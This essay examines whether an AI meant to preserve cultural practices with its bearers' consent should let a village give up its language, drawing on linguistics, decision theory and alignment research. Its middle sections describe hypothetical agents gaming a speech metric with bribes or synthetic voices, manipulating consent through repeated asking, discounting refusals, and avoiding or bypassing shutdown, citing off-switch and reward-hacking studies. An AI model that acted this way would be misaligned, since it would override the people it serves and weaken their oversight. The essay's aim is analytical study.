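# Should an AI that preserves cultures by consent let a community give up its practices?

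## The preservation objective and the choice that tests it

An artificial agent has a preservation objective if its designer gives it the goal of keeping cultural practices in use. The objective is consent-grounded if it depends in some way on the agreement of the people whose practices they are. A problem arises when those same people let a practice go and say they don't mind. No published work appears to treat this situation for AI directly. Linguists, political philosophers and heritage lawyers have long debated it for human preservers, and researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have studied badly specified goals and preferences that shift. Applying their conclusions to an artificial agent requires inference at most steps.

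In an invented village of 400 people, the grandparents grew up with a language spoken nowhere else. The parents use it with the grandparents but speak only the national language to their children, which is also the language of the school, the clinic and the jobs in town. The children understand a few phrases of the old language. No law forbids it, and when visitors ask, the parents say they are content with how things are going. An agent with a consent-grounded preservation objective starts work in the village. It can record speakers, write lessons, translate and spend a modest budget. If nothing changes, the last person able to hold a conversation in the old language will die in about sixty years.

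Gapun, a real community of around 200 people in the rainforest of Papua New Guinea, comes close to this case. Fewer than 50 of them speak the local language, Tayap. *What's Left Unsaid When a Language Dies*, Sophie Chao's review in SAPIENS of a 2019 book by the anthropologist Don Kulick, reports that the villagers themselves encourage Tok Pisin, the country's most widely spoken language, and that the death of Tayap troubles them less than an outsider might expect. Chao also traces the change to colonizers, missionaries, contract labor and logging companies, so Gapun is not a clear example of free choice. The invented village has no such history yet, but we can add one to see whether the answer changes.

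### What counts as a lapse

A practice is a language, ritual, craft, custom or body of knowledge that people learn from one another and keep up. Its bearers are the people who carry it on and could pass it on. In the village, these are the grandparents and parents, but not the children. Transmission is the passing of a practice to new bearers, usually children. A practice lapses when its bearers are still alive but stop using it or passing it on.

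People in the village still use their language but have stopped passing it on to their children, and languages usually decline in that order. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, a page from one of the standard catalogues of the world's languages, describes parents who begin to use only a second language with their children, after which the older language runs out of first-language speakers and may eventually fall out of use. This makes it hard to intervene, because the step that largely settles the outcome happens at home, decades before the language falls out of use, and doesn't look like a decision.

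A practice can end through language shift, assimilation or deliberate abandonment. Language shift is the replacement of one language by another in a community's daily life, usually over two or three generations. Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, gives his own family as an example: six of his eight great-grandparents were native Yiddish speakers, nobody taught him the language, and he does not regret this. Assimilation is broader. A group adopts the ways of a larger society until its own are no longer distinct, whether under force, for advantage or because it wants to. In the historian Eugen Weber's account, which Davis takes from the essayist Nikhil Krishnan, peasants who spoke Occitan, Breton or Basque became Frenchmen this way, with a good deal of violence and humiliation. Deliberate abandonment is an explicit decision to end a practice, made by the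 people who keep it or by their leaders, as if village elders resolved to hold the harvest rite one last time.

When a community abandons a practice such as the harvest rite, the decision has a date and someone is responsible for it. An agent looking for the moment of consent will find a meeting. Language shift has no such date or responsible person, so the agent will find only thousands of ordinary conversations at dinner.

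Other events look like a lapse from a distance, including the death of the bearers. An essay in The Spectator Australia contrasts languages such as Yana, whose speakers were killed, with small languages that peacefully give way to bigger ones. The line is harder to draw when only one speaker remains. SAPIENS's *Why Are Languages Worth Preserving?* describes a linguist's meeting on the island of Malekula in Vanuatu with Ariep, the last fluent speaker of Naati, who fears that the language will soon disappear after his death. His death would be the visible end, but the language has already mostly stopped being passed on, since only a few relatives have partial knowledge of it. The Spectator essay goes further and holds that a last speaker already has only half a language, because the basic unit of any language is the conversation.

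A practice can also change into a new form. Nobody speaks as Chaucer did, though English parents never stopped passing English on. Davis seriously asks whether we should weep for Chaucer's English, and he observes that modern Hebrew has changed radically in a century even though an academy tries to keep it stable. This kind of change isn't a lapse, though people can dispute where one ends and the other begins. A purist will ask why a language was worth rescuing if its rescuers then let the dominant language replace it word by word.

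Finally, people may continue a practice but refuse outside recognition for it. Suppose the villagers keep the harvest rite but won't let the agent film it or enter it in any register. An agent that measured survival by its own archive would wrongly record a loss, and might try to restore a rite that the villagers still perform.

A community can also sometimes revive a practice that has lapsed. A language is called dormant when it has no fluent speakers but a living community still regards it as its own. Cornish was extinct or nearly extinct by the end of the nineteenth century, and Davis estimates that it now has about 500 fluent speakers.

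### How many languages are in this position

Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) cites Ethnologue's count of 7,159 languages worldwide, of which 3,193 (44 percent) are endangered. Another 3,479 are stable, and 487 are institutional, meaning that governments, schools and the media use them. A language counts as endangered once its users begin to pass on a more dominant one to their children. The village's language would therefore count as endangered today, even though every adult is still fluent.

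The count of languages is less exact than its four digits suggest. Sallabank (2023), in *Linguistic Diversity*, points out that Ethnologue's total rose from about 6,000 languages in 2000 to 7,168 in March 2023, while linguists were warning of mass extinction. Much of the rise comes from changes in cataloguing. One edition removed ten languages, only four of them because they had died out, and added 22, most of which cataloguers had not identified before. Whether two ways of speaking are one language or two is partly a political question, and groups campaign over it. The endangered share has changed less. It is about 40 percent in the text that Sallabank quotes, about 42 percent in Ethnologue's *How many languages are endangered?*, and 44 percent in the 2026 report. Forecasts are much less precise. The 2019 essay on Naati describes 50 to 90 percent of languages as vulnerable to extinction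 by the end of the century.

None of these totals sorts languages by why parents stopped passing them on, and opinion about the reasons is sharply divided. *Language as Refuge*, a letter to the editor in World Literature Today, quotes the Mixe scholar Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil: "Languages do not die. They are murdered." If she is right about nearly all lost languages, the contented village is mostly hypothetical. Davis's Yiddish-speaking ancestors suggest that such communities do exist, though even he calls Yiddish exceptional.

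### Why a designer might want such an objective

One reason to build an AI that preserves cultures is that AI itself may threaten them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence by small steps, treats ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, and notes that until now they have needed human hosts to survive. As a result, practices that helped their hosts tended to spread, and practices that badly harmed them tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. If machines come to produce and carry much of culture, a practice's survival will depend less on whether it helps people, and a designer might reasonably want a system to look after the practices that people carry. *Culture in the Code* (2026) raises the more immediate concern that AI systems built on narrow assumptions about human beings may destroy the practices that give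 people's values their meaning.

Another reason to preserve a practice is the good it does the people who keep it. The essay on Naati cites youth suicide rates in British Columbia that are more than six times lower in Indigenous communities where at least half the people speak the native language. Davis accepts that such research strengthens the case for preservation but questions the direction of causation, since people who are already doing better may have more energy to study the language. He is similarly careful about the scientific argument, because linguists' interest in unusual grammar justifies recording a language thoroughly, which costs far less than sustaining a community of speakers. A designer motivated mainly by science should perhaps build only an archive.

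People have begun to propose AI for this kind of work. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) asks whether culturally grounded AI can bring the Chinese language Hakka and its culture back into mainstream society. Such projects differ from what the field usually calls cultural alignment, which is fitting a model to a culture's values. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) criticize the common method of taking those values from standardized surveys and want users to shape them through interaction. With either method, a model that fitted the village's values perfectly would presumably reflect the parents' contentment and help the children with their homework in the national language.

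### How the objective can go wrong

Suppose the designer scores the agent by the number of hours a week in which people in the village speak the old language. The agent could raise the score by paying grandparents to talk into a microphone, paying parents for each sentence they address to a child, getting the clinic to treat only patients who ask in the old language, or lobbying against the road to town. It could also take its first year of recordings as the standard and correct every borrowed word from then on, which would keep the language exactly as it was but make it unpleasant to speak. If the score counted speech from any source, the agent could raise it by playing synthetic voices in an empty room, even if nobody spoke the language anymore.

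These are cases of perverse fulfilment, a familiar idea in alignment research, in which an agent meets the objective as written in a way that nobody wanted. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile and which does so by manipulating their facial muscles. The summary adds that a clever system would know what its makers had meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles. *Edge instantiation* offers a reason to expect such results from a strong optimizer. The highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme one that looks to us like a very unnatural version of what we had in mind, or not like a version of it at all.

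There is some evidence from current systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward, and traces them to either a flawed score or gaps in the environment. The paid sentences would belong to the first kind and the clinic's new rule perhaps to the second, but the paper calls the boundary fuzzy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small test environments to text and gave each a reward that the model could observe and a hidden one that represented the real aim. Without training on the tasks, frontier models scored high on the observed reward in several environments while failing the hidden one. Further training with reinforcement learning did not fix this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are toy settings, and the paper leaves for later work whether the results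 transfer to agents that use tools.

Cultural practices seem especially exposed to this, because their outward form is much easier to measure than their meaning. Participants in the workshops behind *Beyond Bias* (2026) said repeatedly that generated work could be accurate in style and still miss the social, political and historical meaning of a practice. Human teaching can have a similar effect. The linguist Suzanne Romaine, whom Davis quotes, found that languages such as Irish, Basque and Hawaiian lose their most complex and irregular parts when children learn them mainly at school. An agent that filled the village school with lessons might report that a language had fully recovered even though the children spoke a noticeably simpler version of it.

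### Consent as the repair, and its difficulty

A list of banned outcomes, such as bribes, rules at the clinic and interference with roads, would never be complete. The villagers would not have agreed to most of the bad outcomes, so the natural repair is to make the agent's work depend on their agreement. Proposals for cultural AI take a similar approach. *Beyond Bias* reports concerns about consent, ownership and extraction, and calls for communities to help govern the systems. Requiring agreement would still not prevent every bad outcome, since people can agree to take money for a performance they no longer care about.

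Requiring consent also gives the agent a new measure to game. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which looks at deployed models, describes sycophancy, or telling people what they like to hear, as a well-documented form of specification gaming. An agent that needs the village's consent can ask at a good moment, leave out the drawbacks, raise the offer, and ask again next month if the answer is no. If refusing only postpones the lessons, the villagers haven't consented. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* describes the same danger in ordinary projects, where participants may be consulted without having enforceable decision rights.

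A community's refusal therefore has to count. But an agent that accepted every refusal would preserve nothing in the village. It would ask, hear that the parents are content, and leave, and the language would end on the same day as it would have without the agent. Such an agent would still have plenty to do elsewhere, because many communities want their language but lack the means to keep it. In Tyendinaga Mohawk Territory in Ontario, according to the essay on Naati, a "language nest" surrounds children with Mohawk all day, as part of a large effort on scarce resources after decades of persecution.

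In Tyendinaga, though, the same action serves two goals. One is continuity, which means that a practice continues to be used and transmitted. The other is autonomy, the bearers' power to decide for themselves, alone or together, what becomes of their practices. A designer who watched the agent help at the language nest could not tell which goal it was pursuing. In the village the two goals require different actions, so the agent's behavior there would show which one the designer had built in. Developers may well want both. In the document that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic warns against a homogenization of views and also lists people's autonomy and right to self-determination among the things to weigh, in no particular order.

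*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, suggests aiming somewhere between the two, by preserving the conditions that any moral community needs to deliberate and evolve. By that standard, the village could lose its old language and the agent would still have done its job, provided the village had been able to think the matter over. It is not obvious that it has, because nobody called a meeting, and the parents each began at some point to speak to a baby in one language and not the other.

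## Four roles consent can play in the objective

A designer who wants the village's consent to matter must decide what role it plays in the agent's objective. Consent can limit the means the agent may use. It can be a condition that continuity must meet before it counts at all, or evidence about whether continuity is good for the villagers. It can also be the goal itself, so that only carrying out their free decision counts. All four objectives can fairly be called "consent-grounded", and a designer could honestly tell the villagers that any of them takes account of their wishes. Alignment research doesn't seem to have a standard version of this list, and only consent as evidence has a developed theory.

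Suppose the agent has offered to teach the children the old language, and the villagers have declined but don't mind hearing its case. It could hold film evenings, invite speakers from a place where a language has come back, and talk to couples who are expecting a baby. This campaign has a 0.3 probability of persuading the village to take up the language again. Otherwise, the language lapses. Continuity is worth 10 and a lapse is worth 0. All the numbers about the village are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

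### The formulas

In each formula, *a* is a plan the agent could carry out, and E[X | *a*] is the expected value of X under that plan, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. C is the worth of continuity, either 10 or 0. A plan's worth is the agent's score under that plan minus its score if it does nothing.

With consent as a limit on means, the agent should

maximise E[C | *a*], choosing *a* only from P,

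where P is the set of plans whose methods the bearers have not refused. The lessons are outside P, but the campaign is inside it and is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent campaigns. A refusal takes one method off the list and leaves the aim as it was. If the film evenings fail, the agent has reason to look for some other method that nobody has thought to refuse, and the villagers could spend years turning down one suggestion after another. A stricter designer could restrict P to plans that the bearers have expressly approved. Silence would then be enough to stop the agent, though it would still gain by getting them to say yes.

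With consent as a condition of value, the agent should

maximise E[G × C | *a*],

where G is 1 if the bearers endorse the continuation of the practice and 0 if they don't. A language that people went on speaking only because the agent had cornered them would score nothing. But the designer also has to say when the endorsement must exist. If endorsement won later counts, the campaign is worth 0.3 × 1 × 10 = 3, because any villagers it persuades will endorse the language by then. If only existing endorsement counts, G is 0 whatever happens next, and the campaign is worth 0.

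If consent is a condition of value and later endorsement counts, the campaign gets the same score as it does under a limit on means, but the two objectives still differ. Suppose a compulsory boarding school that teaches in the old language has a 0.6 probability of producing adults who speak it and are glad they do. A limit on means rules the school out as soon as the villagers refuse it. Treating consent as a condition of value gives the school a score of 6, twice the campaign's, because the formula has no term for how people came to endorse the language. Counting only existing endorsement avoids this problem, but the agent would then have to ignore any young parents who changed their minds next year for reasons of their own. The obvious compromise is to count every later change of mind except those the agent caused, but that rule would need its own safeguards.

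With consent as evidence, the agent should

maximise E[V | *a*, *r*],

where V is the good that the outcome does for the bearers, and *r* is their refusal. The agent doesn't know V and has to estimate it. The refusal doesn't forbid a plan or cancel its value. It is information, and the agent weighs it along with everything else it has learned.

With consent as the goal itself, the agent should

maximise E[D | *a*],

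where D is 10 if the bearers' free decision about the practice takes effect, whichever way they decide, and 0 if something overrides it. Continuity doesn't appear in the formula at all. If the agent does nothing, the villagers let the language go as they had decided, and D is 10. If it campaigns, they either come round and take the language up again or stay unconvinced and let it go, and D is 10 in both cases. The campaign therefore adds 0. It could be worth less than that if it wore people down until their decision was no longer free. The agent has more to gain where parents want to pass on a language but the school punishes children for speaking it, since ending the punishment could raise D from 0 to 10.

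### How much a refusal tells the agent

An agent that treats consent as evidence needs a rule for revising its estimate when the villagers refuse. The standard one is Bayes' rule. Let *g* be the hypothesis that continuing is good for the bearers and *b* the hypothesis that it isn't. Then

Pr(*g* | *r*) = Pr(*r* | *g*) Pr(*g*) ÷ [Pr(*r* | *g*) Pr(*g*) + Pr(*r* | *b*) Pr(*b*)].

Pr(*g*) is the prior, the agent's estimate, before it asks anyone, that continuing is good for the villagers. Pr(*r* | *g*) is the probability that they would refuse even though continuing is good for them, Pr(*r* | *b*) is the probability that they would refuse if it isn't, and Pr(*g* | *r*) is the posterior, the estimate after a refusal. If the prior is 0.8, and a refusal has probability 0.2 when continuing is good and 0.7 when it isn't, then the posterior is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.14), or about 0.53, so one refusal takes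 the agent from fairly confident to nearly undecided.

Now suppose the agent believes that the villagers are under pressure, meaning force, penalties, stigma or a lack of alternatives that moves people to give up a practice they would otherwise keep. For example, teachers might mock children who have an accent. Parents might then refuse even if the language would do their family good, so the agent raises Pr(*r* | *g*) from 0.2 to 0.6. The posterior becomes 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.14), or about 0.77, almost back to its starting value. A belief in pressure lets the agent discount a refusal. The belief may be correct, as it often would be in the history of endangered languages, but the arithmetic is the same if it is wrong. If the agent raised Pr(*r* | *g*) to 0.7, the refusal would not change its estimate, and above 0.7 a refusal would make it more confident that the villagers ought to continue.

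The effect grows when the agent asks many people. If it treats each household's refusal as independent evidence, its estimate falls below one half after two refusals on the original figures, but only after nine with the belief in pressure. Households talk to one another, so their answers aren't independent, and an agent that allowed for this would need even more refusals.

To compare this agent with the others, we assume that continuing is worth 10 if it is good for the bearers and −10 if it is not. The campaign is then worth 1.8 before the refusal. After the refusal it is worth 0.2, or 1.6 if the agent believes that pressure influenced the refusal. The table compares these values with those for the other roles. It also includes the compulsory school, without counting any harm from compulsion itself.

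| Role of consent | Worth of the campaign | Worth of the compulsory school |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on means | 3 | Not allowed |
| Condition of value, later endorsement counts | 3 | 6 |
| Condition of value, only existing endorsement counts | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence of value, no belief in pressure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Evidence of value, belief in pressure | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Goal itself | 0 | −10 |

Treating consent as a condition of value, or as evidence of value, does not protect the villagers from force. A designer who wants to protect them has to either limit the means the AI may use or make the villagers' decision the goal.

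### Assistance games

The theory behind consent as evidence dates to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which described a game between a human and a robot that share one reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over those preferences and learns from what the human does. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games.

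The robot should help satisfy the human's desires without adopting them. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee, not want coffee itself. An agent built this way for the village would have no attachment to the old language. Its only reason to preserve the language would be the prior of 0.8, a guess about what is good for the villagers that enough evidence could overturn.

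Watching people is not always a good way to learn what they want. In one game in the 2016 paper, a person makes two office items, paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of her preference would conclude that she liked paperclips much more than staples and would make 90 of them, which is worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each is worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth slightly less to her than two paperclips but shows the robot that her preference is weak. Parents who speak the national language at dinner aren't trying to teach an agent anything, so an agent that only watched them could mistake a slight preference, or a habit, for a strong wish to be rid of the old language.

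Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that computing the best strategies for these games is intractable in general. They identify a class of games in which the human can reveal the goal in a single step, by choosing between actions that would serve the immediate task equally well, and they try the method on a simple block-building example. A village's feelings about its language are probably harder to infer.

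### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The human gets U if the robot acts and 0 if it is switched off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The paper proves that waiting is then never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains nothing by disabling its off switch, because the human would use it only to prevent something bad for her.

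In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her benefit is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice says yes, and her average benefit when she does is 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, asking is only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

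In the village, acting at once would mean starting the lessons unannounced, and waiting would mean proposing them and accepting the answer. If the villagers are rational, the theorem seems to guarantee that an agent which treats consent as evidence will behave as though it needed permission. Rational villagers would never refuse something good for them and would always refuse something bad, so in Bayes' rule Pr(*r* | *g*) is 0 and Pr(*r* | *b*) is 1, and a single refusal would bring the posterior down to 0. The figures of 0.2 and 0.7 describe people who sometimes judge wrongly, so the agent can still disagree with them after they refuse.

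Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot has less reason to wait for a human's decision when it is more certain of what to do and considers the human less rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. What the car should do is clear enough, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

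Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into a threshold for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve. The robot waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β,

where μ is the expected worth of the action, σ² is the variance of the estimate, and β measures the human's irrationality. At β = 0 the human always picks the better option, and as β grows her choices approach the toss of a coin. An agent that expects the lessons to be worth 3, with a standard deviation of 4, would ask first if β were 2 and start without asking if β were 4. It would be the same agent facing the same parents, and only its opinion of their judgment would have changed. A belief in pressure has a similar effect, although pressure pushes answers in one direction and β makes them random.

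### Where deference gives out

Later work found other ways for the robot to stop deferring. Neth notes that Rob might mishear Alice. When the range runs from −10 to 90, asking is only half a point better than booking, so if the line swaps yes and no a little more than 1 percent of the time, Rob does better not to ask. Neth also doubts that an artificial agent would always value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Neth adds that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to these decision rules, so the models describe an idealized agent and don't predict what a language model would do.

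Another is knowledge that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the user knows which version she has. On the new version the wrong code merely fails, but on the old version it crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the expected payoff is 1. If it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the other, the payoff rises to 1.75, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer, and that giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less. An agent that had studied a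 hundred other language shifts might think it knew how the villagers' grandchildren would feel. But it would not know what dinner in the village is like, and its deference would depend on whether it realized that this mattered.

An agent's model of what people care about can also be too simple. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that if a person makes mistakes, a robot that works out her preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows every order. The proof assumes that the robot's model of her is right. When the model lacks something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and it ignores even her first order if no preferences in the model would make that order sensible. Suppose the village's agent had terms for heritage, identity and knowledge of plants, but none for a child's ease at school. It could explain the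 parents' refusal only as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that adding superfluous terms made the robot more obedient, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience while our models of people are this poor.

There may also be no single fact for the agent to estimate. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If a grandmother's stories and a job in town are incommensurable, "continuing is good for them" may be neither true nor false, and there may be no fact for the agent's 0.8 to be the probability of. The same paper grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than rival methods do. A village raises a further problem because it has many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when many humans want different things,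 the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply, and people may have reason to mislead the robot about their preferences.

Some of these failures disappear if a refusal works as a command. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an AI whose reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error. The faulty version has no incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. In half of its runs, or 5 percent of all cases, the human loses 50 as a result, in a game where she can gain at most 2. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the instruction, the human's expected payoff is positive again. The equivalent for the village would be to make refusal a limit on the means the agent may use, so that the agent stops even if its prior of 0.8 was wrong.

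An agent can get around a hard-coded rule by avoiding the situation where it applies. In a further version of Carey's game, the AI can bypass the point where the human could stop it, and the faulty AI does so. An agent in the village could do much the same by never raising the subject, or by choosing methods too subtle for anyone to notice and refuse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to block this evasion. It gives the agent a small set of separate utilities, and its formalism includes a test of whether the off switch still works. The equivalent test in the village would be whether the villagers could still say no and have it count, whatever the agent thought of their reasons.

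### Objectives that mix the roles

A designer can combine these roles. Habdank (2026) combines several in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, which proposes training an AI on a constructed worldview and so far has no experimental results. In this worldview, the universe is a simulation that exists to gather data from human lives. Respect for human choice is the AI's "overriding constraint", which makes consent a limit on means. A competent adult may refuse even life-saving help. Varied lives are valuable only if people live them freely, which makes freedom a condition of value. The AI is also a "steward of human choice", which comes close to making free decision the goal.

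The four roles lead to the same answer for most of what an agent might do in the village. They rule out the boarding school, since it would override the parents' choice and the variety it produced would be worthless, and they allow lessons for a family that asks for them. Persuasion is harder to judge. Habdank lets the AI offer help and information but forbids it to urge its own worldview on the people who rely on it, on the ground that urging from such a system is a form of pressure. That rule concerns the AI's beliefs about the simulation, so extending it to a campaign for a language is an inference. Showing a film about a revived language to people who agreed to come is giving them information, but picking the film because it makes expectant parents cry is closer to urging. An agent that maximised continuity within the permitted means would pick the film that makes them cry.

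## The argument for honoring the choice

Many people would say that the agent should put the film away. The language is the villagers' own, they have let it go, and an outsider who keeps working on them has forgotten whose decision it is. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A practice belongs to its bearers.
2. Bearers may revise what is theirs, and may also end it.
3. An outsider who overrides their revision treats them as a means to diversity.
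4. So a free choice to let a practice lapse should stand.

The argument also relies on the Kantian principle that it is wrong to treat people merely as means, which few of its critics would dispute. A bigger problem is that the word "free" appears in the conclusion but in none of the three premises, so someone who accepts them all can still doubt that the parents chose freely. The conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because it rules out the compulsory boarding school, which overrides the parents, but gives no reason against film evenings, which only try to change their minds.

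### What "belonging" could mean

A community of 400 villagers doesn't own its language the way a family owns a house. The villagers can't sell it or stop a stranger from learning it. In *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas observes that nobody can own a cultural network as private property, any more than they can own a mother tongue. The first premise is therefore false if it is about property.

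The argument for honoring the choice is stronger as a claim about labor. An archive can keep recordings for as long as someone pays for the storage, but a language stays in use only if people spend their days speaking it, and here those people would have to be the villagers. Their authority over the language comes from their authority over what they speak at home. This gives them a strong claim against being made to keep speaking it, but not obviously a claim against anyone else. If a few students in the capital wanted lessons from the agent's recordings, the villagers' indifference would be no reason to refuse them.

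Small revisions are easy to defend. In *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, the linguist Salikoko Mufwene (2016) points out that speakers reshape a language whenever they use it, to suit what they need to express. He regards the replacement of one language by another as part of the same process of adaptation. If the villagers may borrow words for the clinic and the bus without asking anyone, it is hard to say how many more they could borrow before they needed permission.

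Mufwene also asks whether we expect people to be tied to an ancestral culture as they are to a race or an ethnicity. History suggests that they aren't. After invading Gaul, the Franks adopted the Roman style of administration and eventually shifted to Latin as it was turning into the Romance languages. It would be odd to say that they wronged anyone by giving up their own ways.

Still, ending a practice is harder to reverse than revising it. Grandchildren who dislike a borrowed word can drop it, but they can't easily pick up a language that nobody taught them. The second premise is therefore easier to defend for changing a practice than for ending one, because ending it takes an option away from people who had no part in the decision.

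### The linguists' quarrel of 1992

The best-known version of the argument came in reply to *Endangered Languages*, a set of essays in which Hale, Krauss and colleagues (1992) urged linguists to treat language loss as an emergency. Hale, who had worked on eight languages that were by then extinct, argued that the modern losses were of a new kind. He said that through most of history small neighboring communities had merged their ways of speaking, but now politically dominant languages were overwhelming local ones. He compared this to the loss of plant and animal species.

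Michael Krauss called a language moribund once children no longer learned it, and calculated that 149 of the 187 indigenous languages still spoken in the United States and Canada were moribund. He guessed that, at the current rate, 3,000 of the world's 6,000 languages would die in the coming century. The causes he listed ranged from genocide and forced assimilation to television, which he called "cultural nerve gas".

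The essays described programs as well as giving warnings. One covered a bilingual school program among the Hualapai of Arizona, and another a project on the Rama language in Nicaragua, where the constitution allowed for regional autonomy. A third proposed an institution where speakers of Native American languages could hold permanent posts based on their knowledge of those languages. In Guatemala, Mayan speakers were taking charge of Mayan linguistics themselves.

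None of these programs overrides anybody, so the charge of treating people as a means to diversity doesn't fit them well, though it fits some of the motives better. In an earlier paper, *The Ecology of Language* (Mufwene, 1998), Mufwene remarks that linguists worry mainly about the loss of diversity, a concern that very much serves their profession, and that Hale himself came to call it "self-serving". Linguists hoped to learn more about grammar in general from small languages, and Mufwene adds that they hoped this regardless of how the speakers lived.

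An artificial agent could deserve the charge more than any linguist does. If its objective is to maximise continuity within permitted means, the villagers affect its score only as carriers of the language and as people who can refuse a method. Hale had friends among the speakers he worked with, or at least thanked them, and his reasons for wanting a language to live could include their own reasons.

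The premise also leaves out a common reason for overriding people, the belief that it would do them good. A teacher might insist on the old language because she thinks bilingual children will be happier. She thinks she knows better than the parents, but she isn't using them for the sake of diversity, so the argument needs a further premise against paternalism to cover her case.

That objection is closer to the one the phonetician Peter Ladefoged put to Hale and the others in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He had only praise for their work, but he thought responsible linguists could disagree about preservation. He chose the word "responsible" pointedly, because the essays had grown out of a plan for a collection on "responsible linguistics".

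One of his examples was the Toda, a pastoral people of the Nilgiri Hills in southern India. He wrote that many younger Toda wanted to honor their ancestors and also to be part of modern India, and that they accepted this meant giving up their language in daily life. He thought they were entitled to this view and that a responsible linguist should not try to talk them out of it. In his view, a linguist could lay out the facts but could not decide for the speakers what their language was worth to them.

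This goes further than the four-step argument because it rules out persuasion as well as force. The village's agent would have to cancel its film evenings, though it could still tell parents what happened to children elsewhere who grew up with two languages.

His other case, Tanzania, defers to a national project rather than to the bearers of any particular language. The country was striving for unity, the spread of Swahili was a major force in that effort, and many saw tribalism as a threat to the nation. Ladefoged held that it would be irresponsible there to do anything that even seemed to help preserve tribalism. By that reasoning, a linguist should have stayed away even if a Tanzanian village had badly wanted help with its language. We can't cite both cases in support of the bearers' right to decide, since the second would let a government's aims outweigh their wishes. Mufwene notes that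 linguists in the 1960s advised developing countries to promote national languages for the sake of unity, and seldom criticized themselves for it later.

Scientific modesty is another reason to leave speakers alone. The Endangered Language Alliance lists Ladefoged and Paul Newman among those who oppose an activist role for linguists. Newman held that scientific value must justify research on an endangered language. A linguist who followed him would record the grandparents and would not interfere with the parents' decision, but only because it fell outside his job.

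The Toda have not settled the question themselves. India's Press Information Bureau puts their number at a few thousand and describes an elder, Vasamalli, who has been working with a government program to preserve the community's oral heritage. Pallikkutam's *Toda is Out of Danger* adds that the program is about to publish a first reader for children, printed in Tamil script because Toda has no script of its own. In that article, Vasamalli says that the elders no longer teach as they used to, but that many young Toda are interested in their culture. She may have met Ladefoged, since the Endangered Languages Project's *Toda* page includes a word list that he and Jenny Ladefoged collected in the Nilgiri Hills and names a Mrs. Vasamalli among the speakers.

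An article about a government program is likely to feature hopeful young people, so this is weak evidence that Ladefoged misread the community. It is better evidence that a community can hold both views, at once or one after the other. A language takes decades to lapse, and during that time people still choose each day what to speak. An agent that treated a single answer from the first year as final would be honoring a choice the villagers might have since revised. It could instead leave its offer open and let the villagers raise the subject, so that they could change their minds without being pressured by repeated questions.

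### Shift as adaptation

Ladefoged reported that some people were content to give up a language, and Mufwene tries to explain why sensible people do it. He holds that language shift is an adaptive response to a changed "ecology", meaning the social and economic conditions in which people have to communicate. He thinks Native American languages are dying because their speakers entered an economy in which they needed English to survive, and that loss of pride, the usual explanation, has little to do with it.

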